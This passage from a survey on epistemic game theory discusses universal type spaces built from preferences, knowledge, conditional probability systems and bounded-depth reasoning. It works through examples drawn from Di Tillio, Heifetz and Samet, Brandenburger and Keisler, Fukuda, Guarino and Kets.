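This larger space gives a formal meaning to the assumption that everyone maximizes expected utility. In the probabilistic universal type space, all players do so by construction, and nobody can doubt it. In Epstein and Wang's space, some types violate expected utility, so common certainty that everyone maximizes it is an event that can hold or fail. If we fix the utility of each amount, the types with this common certainty form a copy of the probabilistic universal type space.

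Under the second condition, however, all players prefer larger payments in every state, so Ann can't wonder whether Bob prefers 0 to 1. An analyst who wants to model such differences in taste has to include them in S as parameters of the function that turns choices into amounts.

### Almost no axioms

*Subjective expected utility in games* (Di Tillio, 2008) requires only that preferences be transitive and that every act be at least as good as itself. Players may be unable to compare some acts, and they may disagree about which outcomes are better, so a type now includes a player's tastes. However, S and the set of outcomes must be finite.

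This also makes the number of possible preferences finite at every finite order. Suppose the painting is either genuine or a copy, and the only outcomes are a prize and nothing. Then there are four acts and 355 ways to rank them that meet the two requirements. With two players, the state of the painting and the players' first-order preferences can be combined in 2 × 355² = 252,050 ways. Second-order preferences rank acts that depend on these combinations, and the number of such rankings is enormous but finite.

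A type is again a sequence of preferences, one for each order. Di Tillio ensures coherence at each step, as Mertens and Zamir did, by admitting new preferences only if they rank the earlier acts as before. Each act has finitely many outcomes and depends on finitely many orders, so any two acts can already be compared at some finite order, and the limit needs no extension theorem. The result is a universal type space for preferences of this kind.

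Common certainty involves all orders at once, so no act of this kind can depend on it. To discuss it, Di Tillio extends the preferences to more acts, using a continuity condition that serves the same purpose as countable additivity.

Di Tillio also shows that if Savage's axioms hold and this is common certainty, the hierarchy of preferences determines each player's utilities and beliefs of all orders. This is surprising because Ann compares only finitely many acts at each order, and finitely many comparisons can't distinguish a probability of 0.3 from every number near it. But higher orders provide ever finer events to bet on, which makes more exact comparisons possible.

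For the same reason, the result covers only beliefs under which every event of positive probability can be divided into less probable ones, which excludes finite tables such as Siniscalchi's. The beliefs are also unique only because the representation gives each outcome the same utility in every state. If Ann thinks the painting is equally likely to be genuine or a copy, but cares twice as much if it is genuine, the representation would give her a probability of 2/3 that it is genuine.

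### Lists of numbers and sets of probabilities

Ganguli, Heifetz and Lee (2016), in *Universal interactive preferences*, proved that a universal type space exists for a larger class of preferences than Epstein and Wang's. In a working paper with the same title, Ganguli and Heifetz (2012) let S be any measurable space. Each type has preferences over bounded acts that depend on S and the other players' types. The main assumption is that a finite or countably infinite list of numbers can represent how good each act is. A fixed rule compares the lists. If an act's payments rise, none of its numbers may fall, and if a sequence of acts converges in every state, their numbers must converge too.

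Assigning one number to each act covers expected utility and several theories of ambiguity aversion. If each act has several numbers, the rule can compare them lexicographically, or it can favour one act over another only if all its numbers are at least as high as the other's. The second rule leaves some acts incomparable.

The numbers must vary continuously, but preferences can be discontinuous. Suppose Ann first compares what tickets pay if the painting is genuine, and considers what they pay if it is a copy only to break ties. She prefers a ticket that pays 1 if the painting is genuine and 0.5 if it is a copy to one that pays 0.99 if it is genuine and 1 if it is a copy. She still does if the 0.99 is raised to any amount below 1. But she prefers the limit of these alternatives, which pays 1 in both cases, to the first ticket. Epstein and Wang's conditions exclude such preferences.

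Ganguli and Heifetz, like Heifetz and Samet, collect the hierarchies that types generate rather than starting with all coherent hierarchies. Continuity of the numbers ensures that each such hierarchy determines one set of preferences over acts that depend on all orders. They obtain a separate universal type space for each length of list and each rule, so players in one space can't be unsure whether others use a different rule.

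An approach closer to the original keeps beliefs but makes them less precise. According to Ganguli and Heifetz, David Ahn (2007) constructed hierarchies of compact sets of probability measures. With such a set, Ann can believe that Bob will go right with a probability between 0.25 and 1, without choosing a single number.

A set of probabilities doesn't determine what Ann should do, however. Galeazzi and Marti (2023), in *Choice Structures in Games*, have an example in which the answer depends on her decision rule. Ann's utility comes first in each cell:

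| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| b | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| c | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| d | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |

Suppose Ann thinks the probability that Bob goes right could be anything from 0 to 1. If she maximizes her lowest expected utility, she picks c or d, which guarantee her 1. If she minimizes her largest possible regret, she compares each choice with the best she could have done against Bob's actual choice. The largest regret is 3 for a and b, and 4 for c and d, so she picks a or b. The same set of probabilities leads to different choices, so Bob needs to know which rule she follows.

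Regret also creates a problem for any theory based on rankings. Suppose Ann puts the probability of Bob's going right between 0.25 and 1. Her largest expected regret is then 3 for each of a, b and c, and 3.25 for d. If a becomes unavailable, she can no longer regret missing the 5, and her largest expected regret falls to 1.5 for c and 1.75 for d but stays at 3 for b. She now strictly prefers c to b, although she was indifferent between them before.

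No single ranking of acts can describe this. Galeazzi and Marti therefore replace preferences with choice functions, which specify the acts a player would accept from each finite set. They construct a universal type space for choice functions and show that it contains the universal type space for preferences.

### Which types behave differently

A hierarchy of preferences could still contain distinctions that never affect behaviour. Bergemann, Morris and Takahashi (2017) examine this in *Interdependent preferences and strategic distinguishability* for players with expected utility preferences that may depend on one another's types. The dependence can be informational, as when Bob knows something about the quality of a good, or psychological, as when Ann cares what Bob is like.

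In the hierarchy that Bergemann and colleagues use, Ann's first-order preferences rank lotteries over outcomes. Her second-order preferences rank acts that give a lottery for each of Bob's possible first-order preferences, and so on. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the players' actions into outcomes. Bergemann and colleagues call two types strategically indistinguishable if, in every mechanism, they have at least one equilibrium action in common.

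They prove that two types are distinguishable if and only if their hierarchies of preferences differ. If the hierarchies differ, some finite mechanism guarantees that the types behave differently. The result holds for equilibrium, rationalizability and any interim solution concept between them. So no mechanism can separate an Ann who gives Bob's low value probability 0.25 and cares twice as much in that case from an Ann who gives it probability 0.4 and cares equally in both cases.

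Morris and Takahashi (2012) report in *Games in Preference Form and Preference Rationalizability* that this result requires a bound on how much utilities can vary between states. Without one, rationalizable choices depend only on first-order preferences.

Their main example shows why variation between states matters even when everyone knows each player's ranking of lotteries. Ann and Bob each get utility 12 from an old restaurant, 15 from a new one and 0 from staying at home. If both say yes, they go to the new restaurant, and if both say no, they go to the old one. If they disagree, they go to the new one with probability 2/3 and otherwise to the old one. Ann's expected utility is:

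| | Bob says yes | Bob says no |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says yes | 15 | 14 |
| Ann says no | 14 | 12 |

No can be Ann's best reply, even though yes appears to be better whatever Bob says, because the new restaurant's utility of 15 may be an average over things she doesn't know. Suppose she thinks that with probability 1/2 Bob says yes and the new restaurant is worth 30 to her, and with probability 1/2 he says no and it is worth 0, which still averages 15. Saying yes gives her 30 in the first case and 12/3 = 4 in the second, or 17 on average. Saying no gives her 20 + 4 = 24 in the first case and 12 in the second, or 18 on average. No is therefore her best reply, and since Bob can reason in the same way, both answers are rationalizable.

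As in interim correlated rationalizability, Ann thinks Bob's choice may be correlated with something she doesn't know. An analyst can get the same result from an ordinary type space by adding states to S. Morris and Takahashi assume that the new restaurant's utility is between 0 and 120 in every state. The added states record whether the new restaurant is worth 120 or 0 to each player, and Ann's overall utility of 15 becomes a probability of 1/8 that it is worth 120 to her.

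That probability depends on how the analyst writes down the utilities. If the analyst doubles all of Ann's utilities in the good case, to 24 for the old restaurant and 240 for the new one, her ranking of lotteries in that case doesn't change. But to keep her overall ranking the same, the analyst must also lower the probability of the good case to 1/15. The rationalizable answers then stay the same too.

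This translation works because every permitted utility function can be written as a mixture of finitely many extreme ones in exactly one way. If more than one mixture can produce the same utility function, redundant types may again change which choices are rationalizable, and there may be no ordinary game with the same predictions.

### Preferences that respond to character

In most of these models, Ann cares about Bob's type because it affects what he does or knows. In *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2016) consider players who care directly about each other's character. Their behavioral types describe a person's observable characteristics and personality, and a personality can include how the person's preferences respond to another's type. For instance, Ann may want to share a prize with Bob if he is generous and keep it if he is selfish.

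Such descriptions can be circular, since whether Bob is generous may depend on what Ann is like. Sometimes we can resolve this in steps. If some people always share and others never do, we can describe a third group as those who share only with people who always share, and a fourth as those who share only with the third group.

But suppose there are only two personalities, and each shares with its own kind and not with the other. Each is then generous to one kind and selfish to the other, so no step-by-step description of their preferences can distinguish them unless it starts from an observable difference between them.

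Gul and Pesendorfer construct a canonical space of behavioral types and give a condition that identifies which collections of types are equivalent to parts of that space. They also use the framework to model reciprocity and to distinguish true generosity from strategic generosity. Ann might share with Bob because she wants him to be better off, or only because she expects him to return the favour. If Bob reciprocates only true generosity, her reason for sharing affects his preferences even when her action is the same.

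### What an analyst gives up

Preferences have the advantage of being observable in principle. Dekel and Siniscalchi describe how an analyst could let Ann choose among acts that depend on Bob's choices, then let Bob choose among acts that depend on her preferences, and so on. The analyst can infer ordinary beliefs from these choices only by also assuming that the utility scale is the same in every state. In either case, however, offering the extra choices changes the game and may change what the players expect of each other.

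Common belief in rationality can be defined without probabilities, since it requires only certainty and a ranking of acts. But it may rule out fewer choices. In Galeazzi and Marti's game, if the players maximize expected utility, neither b nor d is ever a best reply for Ann. Bob should go right only if he expects d, so he goes left and Ann picks a. If they maximize their lowest expected utility instead, d can be a best reply, and they can rule out only b.

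Other parts of the theory need the probabilities themselves. Common 0.9-belief, for example, has no clear meaning if the same preferences fit both a probability of 0.9 and one of 0.5. Common priors also depend on the utility scale. Suppose again that it is common certainty that Ann assigns probability 2/3 to the painting being a copy and Bob assigns it 1/3, so that no common prior exists. The same preferences result if both assign it probability 1/2, but Ann cares twice as much about her payoff if the painting is a copy and Bob cares twice as much about his if it is genuine. They then have a common prior and still want to bet against each other. The link between common priors and the absence of agreeable bets therefore relies on the same assumption about utility.

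Separating beliefs from utilities also helps predict how players respond to news. Suppose Ann learns from a trusted expert that exactly half of all paintings like hers are genuine. If she already believed this and cares twice as much in the genuine case, her choices among tickets stay the same. If she gave that case probability 2/3 and cares equally in both, she lowers that probability to 1/2 and starts to prefer a ticket worth 15 if the painting is a copy to one worth 10 if it is genuine. An analyst who knows only her original preferences can't predict whether the news will change her choices.

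## Knowledge, conditional beliefs and limited depth of reasoning

In the models so far, a type has a probability measure or a ranking of acts, and the finite orders of its hierarchy are usually enough to describe it. If players simply know some things and not others, a type may have neither a measure nor a ranking, and the finite orders may not be enough to describe it.

### Knowledge without a universal space

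*Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) defines a knowledge space as a set of states of the world, with an element of S for each state and, for each player, a partition of the states into groups. In a given state, Ann considers possible all the states in the group of her partition that contains it, and she knows an event if the event contains that whole group. What she knows is always true, because the group includes the actual state.

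A knowledge morphism from one such space to another preserves the element of S in each state and maps each of a player's groups onto one of the same player's groups. A knowledge space is universal if every knowledge space on the same S has a morphism to it. Heifetz and Samet prove that no universal space exists if there are at least two players and S has at least two elements, even when the morphisms don't have to be unique.

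Their proof uses orders of knowledge. Events about S have order 0, events about what players know about those events have order 1, and so on. Order ω, the first infinite ordinal, adds events that combine all the finite orders. Order ω + 1 adds events about what players know of these, and the process continues through the ordinals. The rank of a space is the order after which no new events appear.

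If there is a morphism from one space to another, the events of each order in the second space determine those of the same order in the first. If the second space has no new events after some order, neither does the first, so a morphism never leads to a space of lower rank. Heifetz and Samet construct spaces of every rank. No space can therefore be universal, because some other space has a higher rank and so has no morphism into it.

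### Knowledge beyond the finite orders

In Heifetz and Samet's construction, S contains the two results of a coin toss, and each player has a record of sober and drunk hours. A player who is sober at hour 0 knows how the coin landed. A player who is sober at hour 1 knows whether the other was sober at hour 0, a player who is sober at hour 2 knows whether the other was sober at hour 1, and so on. All players know their own records. Nobody can resist drink for ever, so each player stays drunk from some finite hour on. Here are some of Bob's possible records:

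| Bob's record | Hour from which he stays drunk | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Always drunk | 0 | Even |
| Sober at hour 0 only | 1 | Odd |
| Sober at hour 1 only | 2 | Even |
| Sober at hour 2 only | 3 | Odd |

Hour ω comes after all the finite hours. A player who is sober then knows whether the other's number in the middle column is odd or even. This is new information, because Ann is drunk from some finite hour on and can't tell from her earlier knowledge how long Bob stayed sober. Two states can therefore agree on every event of finite order, and so be indistinguishable in a hierarchy with only finite orders, although Ann knows that Bob's number is odd in one and doesn't in the other. At hour ω + 1, a sober player knows whether the other was sober at hour ω, and so on.

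With a countably additive measure, Ann's finite-order beliefs would determine her probability that Bob's number is odd. Her probability for each of his records is a limit of finite-order probabilities, and the probabilities of the odd records add up to the total. Knowledge isn't continuous in this way. Ann may be unable to rule out any finite beginning of Bob's record and still know that the record as a whole is odd. Heifetz and Samet attribute the lack of a universal space entirely to this difference.

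The space of rank ω + 1 has only countably many states, so showing this doesn't require a very large space. In *Hierarchies of knowledge*, Heifetz and Samet (1999) also build a canonical space for each ordinal, in which a type is a sequence of sets. The first set contains the elements of S that the player considers possible, and later sets add the players' lower-order types. The sets must meet Mertens and Zamir's two conditions, that they agree with the lower orders and that the player is certain of their own lower-order types. Each set must also include the actual case.

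Every knowledge space without redundant states fits into one of these canonical spaces, but no single canonical space works for all of them. If a knowledge space has rank α, it fits into the canonical space for the first limit ordinal above α.

### A belief that Ann cannot have

In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler find a related obstacle for beliefs, which, unlike knowledge, may be false. In each of her states, Ann considers a non-empty set of Bob's states possible, and the same holds for Bob. Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She *assumes* it if she also considers possible every state of his in which it is true. Her assumption is thus her strongest belief about Bob and implies all the others.

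Brandenburger and Keisler show that the following can't be true: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

Bob's assumption is wrong if he rules out Ann's actual state. Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she believes that his assumption is wrong. A state x is in D exactly when Bob rules out x in every state of his that Ann considers possible in x. Suppose that, in some state x, Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

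1. In x, Ann considers at least one state of Bob's possible. In each such state, Bob considers possible all the states in D and no others.
2. Suppose x is in D. By step 1, Ann considers possible a state in which Bob considers x possible. But since x is in D, he rules out x in every state that she considers possible, which is a contradiction.
3. Suppose x is not in D. Then Ann considers possible some state in which Bob doesn't rule out x. By step 1, he considers only states in D possible there, so x is in D, which is again a contradiction.

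Step 2 requires Bob to assume D, because if he only believed D, he might rule out some of the states in D, including x.

### Which completeness the theorem excludes

Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if, whenever a statement in that language about one player is true in some state, the other player has a state in which he or she assumes it. They prove that no model is complete for its own first-order language, which contains all the statements built from the two players' possibility relations using "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some".

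If D is non-empty, completeness implies that Bob assumes D in some state, and that in some state Ann assumes that he assumes D. But the argument above shows that she can't even believe this. If D is empty, there is already a simpler statement that no player assumes in any state, such as that Bob rules out nothing or that Ann believes he rules out nothing.

Cantor's theorem gives a weaker result, that two players can't both have a state for assuming each non-empty *set* of the other's states. Counting alone doesn't rule out completeness for a language, because a language with countably many symbols has only countably many statements, and an infinite set of states can contain one for assuming each of them. Complete models exist if the language doesn't mention the players' beliefs. The contradiction arises because the players can also make assumptions about each other's assumptions.

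The theorem leaves several other kinds of completeness possible. In some models, for every non-empty set of one player's states, the other has a type that believes it. One can build such a model by pairing Ann's types one-to-one with all of Bob's states, making each type certain of its paired state, and doing the same for Bob's types. Ann can also have a state for every assumption about Bob, provided that Bob need not have one for every assumption about her. The theorem also does not affect the completeness of the probabilistic universal type space, which concerns measures rather than statements.

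Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that if players can use the analyst's own language, there are statements they can think about but can't assume. They leave open whether a weaker logic can express rationality and belief in rationality, have complete models for every game, and yield the familiar solution concepts.

### Compact sets of possibilities

One way to regain a universal space is to restrict what players may consider possible. Mariotti, Meier and Piccione (2005), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs for Compact Possibility Models*, require each player's set of possibilities to be compact. For two players, the hierarchies with common certainty of coherence then form a type space with

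T = K(S × T),

where K(X) is the set of non-empty compact subsets of X. Every possibility model with compact sets and continuous belief maps has a unique representation in this space.

Bob's drinking record shows how the restriction works. Two records are close if they agree for many hours. We can copy any even record up to some late hour and then add one more sober hour that makes it odd. As we add this hour later and later, the odd records converge to the even one. A closed set that contains every odd record must therefore contain every even record. Since compact sets of records are closed, Ann can no longer consider all the odd records possible while ruling out the even ones. In general, the finite orders completely determine a compact set of possibilities, so nothing new can appear at order ω.

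Compactness also avoids Brandenburger and Keisler's contradiction. They construct models in which each player can assume every non-empty compact set of the other's states. These models are complete for statements built without "not", because all such statements define compact sets. Bob needn't be able to assume "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", because it isn't one of these statements, although its negation is.

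This restriction rules out some ordinary states of mind, such as knowing that a number is odd without knowing any upper limit for it. Within the restriction, however, sets and probabilities are compatible. *Hierarchies of ambiguous beliefs* constructs a universal space whose types have compact sets of probability measures, and this space contains both the standard universal type space and the universal space for compact possibility models.

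### Fixing the depth in advance

In *The existence of universal qualitative belief spaces*, Fukuda (2024) limits the depth of players' reasoning but not their sets of possibilities. The analyst specifies the depth, which may be infinite. Each depth has a universal space into which every model maps in exactly one way that preserves beliefs. The result covers knowledge, other non-probabilistic beliefs, and both additive and non-additive probabilities.

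Heifetz and Samet's proof no longer applies because the maps have to preserve only what players believe within the chosen depth. For example, if players can reason only through finite orders, nobody can think about whether Bob's number is odd, so states in which Ann knows whether it is odd map to the same type as states in which she doesn't. A greater depth separates these states, but the universal space for that depth merges others that differ only at still greater depths. Meier's universal type space for finitely additive beliefs relies on a similar limit on how many measurable events one may intersect.

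The depth of reasoning a model needs depends on how it is used. In infinite games, removing dominated choices can take more than one infinite sequence of rounds, so finite orders of belief may not be enough. Fukuda shows that for any game in which players only rank the outcomes, some canonical model is deep enough for common belief in rationality to characterize the repeated elimination of strictly dominated choices.

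Fukuda (2025), in *The Hierarchical construction of a universal qualitative belief space*, builds the universal space for non-probabilistic beliefs directly from hierarchies. It consists of all the hierarchies that types in some model generate, and these are exactly the coherent ones. Every coherent hierarchy therefore comes from a type, which can fail for countably additive measures when S has no topology.

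### Beliefs after a surprise

Players whose beliefs are ordinary probabilities may still need more than one probability measure if they move in turn. Suppose the painting is worth 8 to both bidders if it is genuine and 4 if it is a copy. Bob, who may have inspected it, bids first, in public. Ann starts out certain that he will bid 2, but he bids 6.

Ann can't find her new belief by conditioning, because she would have to divide by 0. Yet her bid depends on it. If she now gives the painting probability q of being genuine, matching Bob's bid earns her an expected

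q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−1) = 2q − 1,

while a bid of 2 earns her 0. She should match him if q is above 1/2. Bob has to think about q before he bids, because if the painting is genuine, a bid of 6 earns him 1 if she matches it and 2 if she doesn't.

A *conditional probability system* includes such beliefs from the start. It gives the player a measure μ(·|B) for every event B that he or she might observe, with μ(B|B) = 1. The measures must also obey the chain rule: if A is part of B and B is part of C, then

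μ(A|B) · μ(B|C) = μ(A|C).

Suppose Ann had initially given probability 0.4 to Bob bidding 6, and probability 0.3 to Bob bidding 6 and the painting being genuine. The chain rule would require 0.4q = 0.3, so q would be 0.75. If she gave the bid probability 0, the rule becomes 0 · q = 0, which holds for any q. Two types of Ann can therefore have the same initial beliefs but different beliefs after a bid to which both gave probability 0.

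Battigalli and Siniscalchi introduced hierarchies of conditional probability systems in 1999. As De Vito describes them, a first-order belief is a conditional probability system over S, which can include the players' strategies. A second-order belief is a system over S and the other player's first-order systems, and so on. Players condition only on events that concern S, since Ann can observe Bob's bid, for example, but not his beliefs. A type therefore has, for each event the player might observe, one measure over S and the other player's types.

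Battigalli and Siniscalchi constructed a complete type space of all such hierarchies for Polish S. They assumed that every conditioning event is both open and closed. This is true if S is finite, but it fails if Bob can bid any amount, because the event that he bids exactly 6 is then closed but not open. De Vito's construction drops this assumption. Extending results about single measures to these systems takes care, because if one extends the measure for each event separately to a larger collection of events, the new measures may violate the chain rule.

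Battigalli and Siniscalchi also conjectured that a universal type space for conditional beliefs exists without any topology on S. Pierfrancesco Guarino proves this in *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems*. Guarino first collects the conditional hierarchies that types in any type space generate, as Heifetz and Samet did for ordinary beliefs, and shows that they form a terminal type space without redundant types. Guarino then extends Meier's method, which builds a type space from sentences about probabilities, to conditional beliefs. This yields the same type space and allows Guarino to prove that the space is complete, provided there are only countably many conditioning events.

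Completeness matters more in dynamic games because a surprised player may look for an explanation. When Bob bids 6, Ann may ask whether a rational Bob could have had a reason to do so. If the type space contains no type of Bob for whom the bid is optimal, she has to conclude that he is irrational, even though the game allows a better explanation. Brandenburger and Keisler note that Battigalli and Siniscalchi rely on completeness in their analysis of extensive-form rationalizability, a version of rationalizability for dynamic games.

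### Types that stop at a finite order

Experimental economists often describe people who reason for only a few steps as "level-k" players. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) points out that this term may refer either to a player's own depth of reasoning or to a restriction on what the player believes about others.

Willemien Kets separates the two in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*. Each type has its own sigma-field, which determines what it can reason about, and a measure on that sigma-field. One of Kets's examples can be recast as an auction with private values of 4 and 8. Ann has four types, each certain of one pair consisting of a value for Bob and either a type or a set of types:

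| Ann's type | With unlimited depth | With depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (4, b₂) | (4, {b₁, b₂}) |
| a₂ | (4, b₃) | (4, {b₃, b₄}) |
| a₃ | (8, b₄) | (8, {b₃, b₄}) |
| a₄ | (8, b₁) | (8, {b₁, b₂}) |

Bob's types b₁ to b₄ have the same beliefs about Ann, with the letters exchanged. If the depth of reasoning is unlimited, a₁ generates an infinite hierarchy of beliefs in the usual way.

With depth 2, type a₁ is certain that Bob's value is 4 and that his type is b₁ or b₂. Both of these types are certain that Ann's value is 4, so a₁ has a second-order belief. But b₁ is certain that Ann thinks Bob's value is 4, while b₂ is certain that she thinks it is 8. Type a₁ assigns probability 1 to the set {b₁, b₂} but no probability to either type alone, so it has no third-order belief. If Ann were merely unsure which type Bob was, she might instead assign each type probability 1/2.

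The sigma-fields have to match the orders of belief. Kets builds them in much the same way as the groups in the procedure for finding redundant types, starting with all of the other player's types in one set and separating them order by order. Each step uses only the sigma-field from the previous step, so the definition isn't circular for types of finite depth. In the example, every type has depth 2 and considers only types of depth 2 possible. According to Kets, other models of bounded reasoning require players to think that others reason less deeply than they do.

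Kets proves that every hierarchy of finite or infinite depth has a type and that every type generates such a hierarchy. No universal type space exists in this setting, although one does for ordinary types.

Suppose Ann has depth 1 and two types, one certain that a painting is a copy and the other certain that it is genuine. Bob also has two types, each certain whether the painting is a copy or genuine and certain that Ann is right about it. Ann doesn't reason about Bob's beliefs, but both of his types in this space think she is right.

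Now the analyst adds types of Bob who think Ann is wrong. An Ann of unlimited depth could give them probability 0, but an Ann of depth 1 can't, because her sigma-field contains only the set of all Bob's types, which now includes the new ones. The type morphism into the larger space preserves her belief about the painting, but the smaller space is not a belief-closed subset of the larger one. Kets therefore counts Ann's hierarchies in the two spaces as different and proves that no type space contains all the others as belief-closed subsets.

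The difference can matter even if Ann never thinks about it. Kets gives a game in which a type and its image in a larger space have different rationalizable choices, even though the morphism preserves the type's beliefs at every order that a player of that type can reason about. To find everything that players of finite depth might do, an analyst therefore has to consider all type spaces.

This result depends on how one models finite depth and defines containment between type spaces. Heifetz and Kets (2012), in *All Types Naive and Canny*, construct a universal type space for players of finite and infinite depth that contains Mertens and Zamir's space as a belief-closed subset. Pintér and Udvari (2011), in *Generalized type spaces*, also obtain a universal space. They compare type spaces using maps that preserve a player's probabilities wherever the player has them. Their types can also describe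 a player who is unaware of an event, meaning that the player has no probability for the event and no probability for the event of lacking one.
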